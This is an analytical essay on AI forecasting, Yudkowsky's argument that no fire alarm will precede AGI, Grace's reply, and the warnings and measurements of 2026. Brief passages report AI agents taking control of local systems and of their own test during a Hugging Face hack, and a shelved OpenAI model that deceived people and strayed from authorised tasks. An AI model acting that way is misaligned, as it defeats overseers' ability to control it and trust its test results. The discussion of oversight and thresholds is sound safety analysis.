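Reading the trend correctly would have added only five points to this forecast. A correct reading matters more when scores are very low, as on MATH in 2021. Most of the FrontierMath error in 2026 came from an acceleration that neither method could have shown at the end of 2025.

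Todd's other explanation is that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons look much like a return to the older one. From 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, there were 8.4 months left in the year, which gives

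- 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months;
- 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 6.4 hours if it doubles every four months.

The experts' median was exactly 3.4, and Todd's forecast was close to the second figure. The match may be a coincidence, since few panelists probably did this calculation. Expecting a return to the average is usually sensible, because many sudden improvements in other fields fade. That expectation was wrong here because the reasoning models behind the acceleration kept improving.

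Many forecasters expected progress to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and flattens near the top. Knowing the shape doesn't help much unless they also know where on the curve a benchmark currently is. Some LEAP panelists forecast too little progress on FrontierMath because they thought the fastest gains were already over when the best score was 19%. Some AI Digest survey respondents thought SWE-bench Verified had just reached the steep part, and their forecasts were too high.

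Wrong starting figures also caused errors that look like mistakes about progress. LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the share of US working hours done with help from generative AI. Most expected 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the result was 5.7%. But the organisers had given them a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers behind it later revised to 4.1%. The panelists therefore underestimated the level of use even though they overestimated its growth, expecting the share to double when it grew by about 40%.

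### From benchmark scores to dates for AGI

If people who predict benchmarks well also predicted AGI well, it would be much easier to know whose timelines to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. This is a weak test of the link for AI, because the accuracy scores covered a mixture of subjects, from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and the long-term views were about the size of risks, not the date of AGI.

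Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2030, while domain experts gave 9%, though only five domain experts answered. If the four results on AI tests were independent, they alone would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities). They are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four at once, so a ratio of 3 to 1 may be fairer. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would then put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 1% = 7%. Even someone who trusted the experts completely would put it at only 9%. Scores can show which group forecast better, but both groups' forecasts may still be far too low.

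People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI points to Eli Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much a high score means. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy, separate problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge programs and many tasks at once, so an AI that outscores human experts on the test may be far from replacing them at work.

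Progress in mathematics has weakened one version of this argument. Todd had expected AI to take a long time to go from solving hard problems with known answers to finding something new, but it did so within a year. Proofs are unusually easy to check, though, so this success is better evidence about other work with checkable results, such as programming, than about AGI as LEAP defines it.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania accepts that those who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but he sees few signs that it is transforming the economy. People often treat fast improvement and economic transformation as a single prediction. Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment have not appeared, but says that he and most other forecasters expected none by now. Revenue is the main evidence on the other side, since customers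 have paid for AI sooner than even optimistic forecasters expected.

LEAP's members changed their long-range views little after AI beat their forecasts for 2025. When they again rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale of ten, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Changing so little is reasonable for members who never thought benchmarks measured progress towards AGI, but harder to defend for those who had cited low FrontierMath scores as a reason to expect slow progress.

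## The argument that no fire alarm will sound before AGI

The LEAP panelists' steady long-range views fit an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made in 2017. He expected people to keep reacting to progress in this way until AGI arrived. He wrote for readers who thought AGI was too distant to work on its dangers yet, and who assumed they would know when the time had come. His argument has five steps:

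1. People who are unsure about a danger often fail to act because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear by making it common knowledge that it is time to leave, even if the alarm is weak evidence of a fire.
2. Every sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute.
3. Experts judge how near AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and it will feel hard until almost the end.
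4. So no sign will make it common knowledge that AGI is close.
5. Anyone who waits for such a sign will therefore act too late.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### The smoke experiment

The first step relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and piped smoke into the room through a vent.

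| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each of the three students had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%, about what we would expect if each student's chance had fallen to 15% (1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39). Eight groups are too few to measure the rate exactly, but enough to rule out a rate near 98%.

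The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student wonders whether the smoke is dangerous and glances at the others for a clue, while trying to look calm so as not to seem frightened. Each then sees two calm faces and concludes that there is probably nothing to worry about, so the three may all stay even if each was privately worried.

Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy* also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will go first. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this with students who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. The students couldn't see how other listeners were reacting, so they couldn't be misled by calm faces. Even so, only 31% of those who thought four others were listening went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 85% of those who thought they were the only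 listener.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a later review of the experiments, also found that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. But someone in a group may still act even if each person is less likely to. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, with an average of about 16 bystanders present. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were there. The two findings are compatible, because if each of 16 people acts independently with a 15% chance, at least one will act 93% of the time. A street fight is also much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent.

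Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He argued that if people hesitated at smoke because a fire seemed too unlikely, they should hesitate even more at an alarm. Since they don't, he concluded that they hesitate at smoke because they worry about what others will think. One reader of the essay replied that they did hesitate more at alarms, and normally ignored them.

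### Why people discount a feat once AI achieves it

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be signs that AGI was near, but he expected that people could also explain each one by saying the task was easier than it looked. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that computers master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most.

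Chess, which many early AI researchers had treated as the core of intelligence, was one of these tasks. Suppose an observer before Deep Blue's victory in 1997 saw a 5% chance that programmers had found broadly intelligent methods, which would certainly win. The observer also saw a 20% chance that some narrow trick would be enough. After the victory, the probability of broadly intelligent methods should be

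0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21%.

(The figures are invented.) The observer should consider broad progress four times as likely as before, but still think a narrow trick is the more likely explanation. So it was reasonable to discount the victory heavily, but not to ignore it.

Go is a harder case. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using more general methods than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. But he admitted that nobody knew how many years usually separate a victory at Go from AGI, and that finding out would require watching something like a thousand Earths. One reader asked who had named Go beforehand as a sign that AGI was close. Another replied that it had been on their list, and that the result had made them far more worried. Unless people publish such lists beforehand,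 it is hard to tell whether they have changed their criteria.

In 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and in a 2026 interview with Sanderson, Patel called that answer wise and correct.

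Sanderson's explanation resembles Yudkowsky's. Students can train for many Olympiad problems, and by 2024 a program could solve a geometry problem in 19 seconds, largely by brute force. AI was weakest at combinatorics, where the problems are more like playful puzzles. Two of the six problems in 2024 happened to be combinatorics, and Sanderson thinks AI would have won gold that year if the exam had included more geometry instead. The year AI reaches a symbolic milestone can therefore depend partly on which problems the examiners choose.

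Patel then asked whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do much ordinary work. Sanderson said it would depend on the solution. A proof that connects two existing fields would suit an AI that knows both and would be little evidence of its ability to do office jobs, while a proof that needed a new body of ideas would be more significant. Sanderson's reason for discounting the first kind of proof is much more credible than one invented afterwards, because he gave it before seeing a proof.

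Sanderson's correct answer about the Olympiad complicates Yudkowsky's argument. People may dismiss a supposed sign of AGI because they understand the task, not because they are afraid of looking foolish. But the overall pattern is the one Yudkowsky expected. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as indicators, and few observers concluded that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky allowed that a working AGI would be an unmistakable sign, but even that may not settle the matter, since the researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed about whether AGI already exists.

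### The silent panel

According to Yudkowsky, the heads of AI laboratories in 2017 commonly gave three reasons for thinking AGI was far away. They didn't know how to build it with the tools they had, they found it hard to get even modest results, and they saw every day how little common sense their systems had. He expected all three to remain true until AGI was almost finished.

Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what a student can do in a week. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate today to do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks then. The most common answer was five. Researchers get better tools quickly, but they use them on harder problems, so their work feels as difficult as before. They may be expecting to build AGI with the tools they have now.

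He also imagined what sceptics would say shortly before AGI arrived, for instance that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AIs now do both, and sceptics point instead to other gaps, such as AI's trouble with long, untidy projects. This shift fits his general claim better than it fits his specific examples.

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is a story about a conference panel. Most of the famous researchers on it agreed that AGI was very far off, while two said nothing. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between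 50% and 60%, and a few months later a program reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists had no real model of progress. In his view, anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should be able to name plenty of things that will be impossible in two. But he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which requires people to find the exact limit of what is possible. A sports fan can be sure that nobody will run a marathon in an hour this decade without knowing whether the record will fall next month. Yudkowsky also mentions, as a joke, that Demis Hassabis was in the room and might have told DeepMind to do whatever the panelists named, which gave them a more ordinary reason for caution. The forecast about Winograd schemas was narrowly correct, since programs did not reach 90% until 2019.

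Researchers have since answered many questions of this kind, and most of their forecasts of AI test scores were too low. This supports Yudkowsky's view that experts underestimate future AI progress. It is less clear that they have no models at all, since many gave detailed reasons for their forecasts.

### What waiting requires

Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Someone who really believed preparation should begin later would have a schedule listing each task and its start date. Yudkowsky saw no such schedules for AGI and concluded that people were procrastinating.

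He had seen the same behaviour among donors to his institute. Those who gave one year usually gave again the next, while those who planned to give "next year" often postponed again when that year came.

He also proposed a test for readers who felt too uncertain to act. They first imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, then imagine that everyone else believes it too and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier in the second case, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back, because it is the same in both cases.

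A useful alarm must also come early enough. If the necessary research takes ten years, a sign that everyone accepts two years before AGI is eight years late. Several readers suggested possible alarms, such as an AI-caused disaster at a nuclear power station, but few said how much warning these would give. Yudkowsky thought there might be no warning, and gave a sizeable probability to AGI coming from a secret project that outsiders would notice only after it succeeded.

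### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agrees with about half of the essay but thinks Yudkowsky misunderstood fire alarms. The psychologist Dominic Abrams repeated part of the smoke experiment on camera, adding a ringing alarm. A woman alone in the room got up to investigate, but people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a fire warden did. Abrams told Grace that groups without actors were also slower than people on their own, but his team never published those results.

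Research on evacuations partly supports her. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four apartment buildings. Most residents who heard the alarm began to leave after about two and a half minutes, though some residents left after 30 seconds and others after more than 24 minutes. They knew a drill was due that week, which may have made them slower. Jelenewicz writes in *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate* that people in public buildings typically respond slowly, if at all.

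Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, for instance because they are asleep. Sleeping people need to know about the fire more than they need permission to look frightened. *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response* (2023) describes 17,000 American mobile homes with smoke alarms outside the bedrooms. About as many fires broke out as statisticians had predicted, but nobody died.

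She also thinks that people leave because an authority has told them to. A student who walks out of a dormitory when the alarm rings isn't showing fear, because staying would mean an argument with the university. The official who wrote the rule wasn't showing fear either, because they wrote it calmly, long before any fire. An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason for leaving other than their own fear.

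Second, she argues that people often act on risks without anything like an alarm. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and investigated them. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few biologists. It grew until researchers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, although some scientists opposed these to the end. Climate change and Covid also caused great concern, though people never fully agreed about either.

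In each case somebody raised the problem early and risked embarrassment, which made it easier for the next person to speak. Philpot's bystanders may be another example, since nearly four people intervened in the average conflict. But governments had years to correct their mistakes on ozone depletion, and they might not have that long with AGI. Grace admits that this gradual process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI, and suspects that people will agree to act on AI too late.

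Grace is less sure than Yudkowsky that embarrassment about fear explains the smoke experiment. The students who stayed said they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They also claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room, which the results contradict, so their explanations may not be reliable. Groups may have been right to stay calm, since the smoke was harmless.

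Outside the laboratory, people express fears all the time, often on poor evidence, and within some political groups it is more embarrassing not to be afraid. Grace points out that it can feel just as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or to be the first to dance. She suggests that leaving a room looks like a bid to lead the group, and that people dread having nobody follow. One could test this by having someone announce, "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." The announcement should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they are afraid of seeming to take charge. Grace suspects it would make leaving easier, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

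Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about what happens before AGI. Yudkowsky expected opinion to remain roughly as confused as it was in 2017 until very near the end, while Grace expected evidence and concern to build up gradually. Grace has been closer on the direction of opinion, because the dates in her surveys of AI researchers have moved much earlier since 2016 without any single event that everyone accepted as decisive. But Yudkowsky was right that experts would not come to agree, since forecasts made in 2026 still differ by about two decades on when AGI will arrive.

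### Can anyone refute the claim, and what does early action cost?

Yudkowsky's claim is hard to disprove before AGI arrives. It holds as long as no agreed signal appears. If the public suddenly becomes frightened of AGI, he can still say that this isn't a real alarm, because he wrote that any general panic would be unrelated to the true date except by coincidence. Only people who have seen AGI arrive can tell whether everyone had accepted a real signal in time.

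The absence of an alarm is also not evidence of when AGI will arrive, since one would expect no alarm whether AGI were two years away or forty. Yudkowsky accepts this, and presents his argument as a reason not to wait for a signal, not as evidence that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky's essay also makes a more testable claim, that it might become socially acceptable to say AGI was ten years off only "very soon before the end". By 2025 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly predicting it within a few years. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about how long such predictions would remain socially unacceptable.

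He also sets a very high standard by asking for a sign that everyone accepts. The managers and officials who could slow AI development are a small group, and an event could create common knowledge among them without convincing the public. In 1940, for example, physicists stopped publishing on fission without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

Acting early has drawbacks, which the essay hardly discusses. Someone who starts too soon may prepare for the wrong technology. Yudkowsky's examples of useful work in 2017 concerned AIs that learn by pursuing rewards, but the leading systems of the following years began as language models. Urgency can also lower the quality of research. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.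 False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next alarm, as Jelenewicz notes about fire alarms in buildings.

None of this justifies waiting for certainty. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if AGI arrived within ten years. It is worth taking if the probability of AGI arriving by then is above 10%. But if the probability is 15%, the precaution will prove unnecessary 85% of the time. People who take sensible precautions against unlikely disasters should therefore expect to look foolish most of the time, and fear of embarrassment could do a lot of damage by deterring them.

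### Alarms, warning shots and ordinary evidence

People often use "fire alarm" for any alarming news about AI, which confuses three different things.

| Kind of signal | What it does | In a burning building | With AI or driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Changes the estimates of people who notice it | A faint smell of smoke | The jump in FrontierMath scores in 2026 |
| Warning shot | Reveals a larger danger through a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe | A small fire in the kitchen | A Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in 2023 |
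| Fire alarm | Makes it common knowledge that action is due | A siren that everyone obeys | No agreed example |

A warning shot can be strong evidence and still fail as an alarm, because people who all know about an accident may disagree about its lesson. Yudkowsky doubts that institutions that have ignored earlier evidence will learn much from accidents. He argues that a country careless enough to use nine-digit numbers as passwords for bank accounts won't suddenly become competent when a hundred million of those numbers leak. The Cruise accident had more effect because California's regulator could act on it without waiting for everyone to agree about driverless cars.

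But an alarm may provide little evidence. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, some people saw the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a partial alarm because it made the public aware of AI and more people then began to work on AI safety. Specialists had been able to use similar models for some time, so the main news for them was that other people were now paying attention.

Since people build fire alarms, Grace suggests building one for AI. Researchers would choose a measure of AI's abilities, agree in advance on the level that should trigger a response, and persuade someone with authority to enforce that response. If they set the level years ahead, they can act when AI reaches it without having to look frightened. It is hard to choose a measure that will still work when it is needed. The tasks behind METR's time horizon, which would have been an obvious candidate, are already too easy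 for the best models.

Individuals can set a trigger for themselves. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* describes its author's decision in 2026 to declare a "personal fire alarm", more than three years after first considering it, partly because AI had taken over all the programming in the author's job. Such a trigger can stop someone from putting off a decision indefinitely, but it doesn't signal to anyone else that it is time to act.

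## The warnings of 2026 and how people answered them

Grace proposed choosing the measure and trigger for an AI alarm in advance. Researchers and companies had tried parts of this before 2026. METR had asked forecasters which future results would change their minds, and AI companies had named levels of ability at which they would strengthen their safeguards. Several serious warnings arrived between July and November 2026, so the year is a fair test of whether such preparations help people agree.

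### Signs that forecasters chose in advance

In 2025 METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as tripling in speed if effective compute grew at least as much in any two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

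The participants then gave new estimates, supposing each time that AI had achieved a particular result.

| Supposed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some far more sceptical |

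RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027, and seeing a result they expected can't raise their forecasts much. If a forecaster is 90% sure of a result, seeing it can raise an 8% forecast to at most 8.9% (0.08 ÷ 0.9). Likewise, someone whose forecast would rise from 8% to 18% after a success on month-long projects must have given that success at most a 44% chance (0.08 ÷ 0.18).

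Success on month-long projects would nearly close the gap between the groups, but only because the superforecasters would move toward the experts. The groups would still disagree widely about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability for each was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap remained even when participants were asked to suppose a tenfold acceleration. These medians are fragile because the study had only 18 participants, as METR acknowledges.

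By 2026 the most informative sign had only partly appeared. AIs were completing programming projects that would take people months, provided the AIs could easily check their own results. But open-ended research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, so a forecaster who had named this sign could reasonably say it had not yet appeared.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

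Companies use capability thresholds to commit themselves to safeguards before they know a model's test results. A company describes a dangerous ability, promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it or comes close, and tests its models for it. OpenAI was following such a system when it raised its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons in 2025.

But the company also judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and a strict judgement may cost it money. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case on this risk and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the case overlooked how much AI could speed up research before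 automating it fully.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

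How much AI appears to have improved can depend on the measure used. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only about 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or roughly a month of progress. The problem may be getting worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

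### July to September

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably knew about unreleased systems, which made the letter more informative than a warning from outsiders. Signing together also made speaking up less embarrassing, because nobody had to be the only one worried. Because the letter asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, people could sign it while disagreeing about when AGI would arrive.

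Another warning came by accident that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to thezvi, the agents ended up in control of OpenAI's local systems and of the test they were supposed to be taking. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that the incident was not yet a big story in mid-August, but that later reports showed it was much worse than people had thought. By then many Americans were already angry about data centres, and Sun thinks the two concerns reinforced each other. If so, public worry rose partly for reasons unrelated to how close AGI was.

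On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. The hosts of the ChinaTalk podcast said that Trump had called the whole thing a conspiracy.

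Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had done badly in tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended. It deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving a planned release is stronger evidence of OpenAI's concern than an essay would be. The test results showed that the model was unsafe, but they didn't show that AGI was near. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

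### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most influential evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

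METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

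METR was confident that Anthropic's computing power had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of only

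1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.

In this example, even an infinitely fast AI could raise the factor only to 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.45) unless it took over more of the work. Further acceleration therefore depends on what still limits progress. METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the assessment.

METR also said the acceleration could be smaller than it looks, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR said it could instead be larger if some growth rates are still rising or if the index understates the effect on real work. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the same graph as showing a single jump in scores with the first Mythos model, followed by growth about 1.63 times as fast as before. If that reading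 is right, a trend line drawn through the jump is too steep for forecasters to extend into 2027.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust a team whose members disagreed about parts of the evidence, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts in their favour.

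### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence later in November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, contains a measure of how well each of the company's base models predicts text, here OpenAI's own computer code. If a model gives probability *p* to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is

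the average of −ln *p* over all tokens.

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, assuming natural logarithms. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a score of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, but more than three years at the old one.

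The factor of seven probably exaggerates the change in the underlying research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The data fit this quite well. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91, which is at least half the new rate. It then hardly moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should keep falling at the new rate or faster if AI is doing more and more of the research.

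Pachocki's explanation falls between these two. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI had already contributed to the design of the most recent models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might come from the way OpenAI made the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

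Pachocki also proposed using pretraining loss as an alarm with a fixed response. Companies would agree on a level that no model may pass until researchers have reached some concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI. Microsoft soon published its own figure, 0.819. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, released the company's loss curves on 4 December, but objected that the measure misses what models learn in later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models:

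| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had conceded this weakness in his post. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This would be harder to evade than a single limit, but companies would have more to argue about when deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

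### Who changed their minds

The AI researcher Paul Christiano shifted furthest towards expecting a specific danger very soon. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. Over the previous two months, AI had done far better at mathematics and computer science research than he expected, and METR's assessment then suggested that progress at Anthropic had doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. He thinks there is a more than 10% chance that people will lose control of AI within the year if companies don't slow down. He wants them to pause research on more capable models until their security and safety work catches up.

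Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. Pachocki also compares AI research to mathematics, but warns that AI research relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power.

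Other people saw the same events and did not change their forecasts. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for the full automation of work. Erdil has long thought that high benchmark scores are weaker evidence about real jobs than forecasters such as Eli Lifland believe, and METR's main figure comes from benchmarks. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Someone who holds that view has good reason to prepare now, even though the median is fourteen years away.

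In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Their disagreement is about AI's effects on society, which they argue will come slowly because people and organisations change slowly. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Naam makes a related point, citing figures from inside Google and OpenAI that show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. None of this contradicts METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at one company.

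Reasonable people can react so differently because a report's effect depends on what they thought it would say if AGI were still far away. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to superintelligence by the end of 2028, and is 90% sure that METR would find a doubling in that case. If the reader otherwise saw only a 30% chance of such a finding, the report should raise the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

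If the reader thought a doubling 70% likely even without superintelligence, the result is only 24%. (The figures are invented.) Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already expected such a finding, made only minor changes after reading METR's report. On his blog, thezvi, he worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

### What companies and governments did

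Changes of policy were smaller than changes of belief, and most came from the companies.

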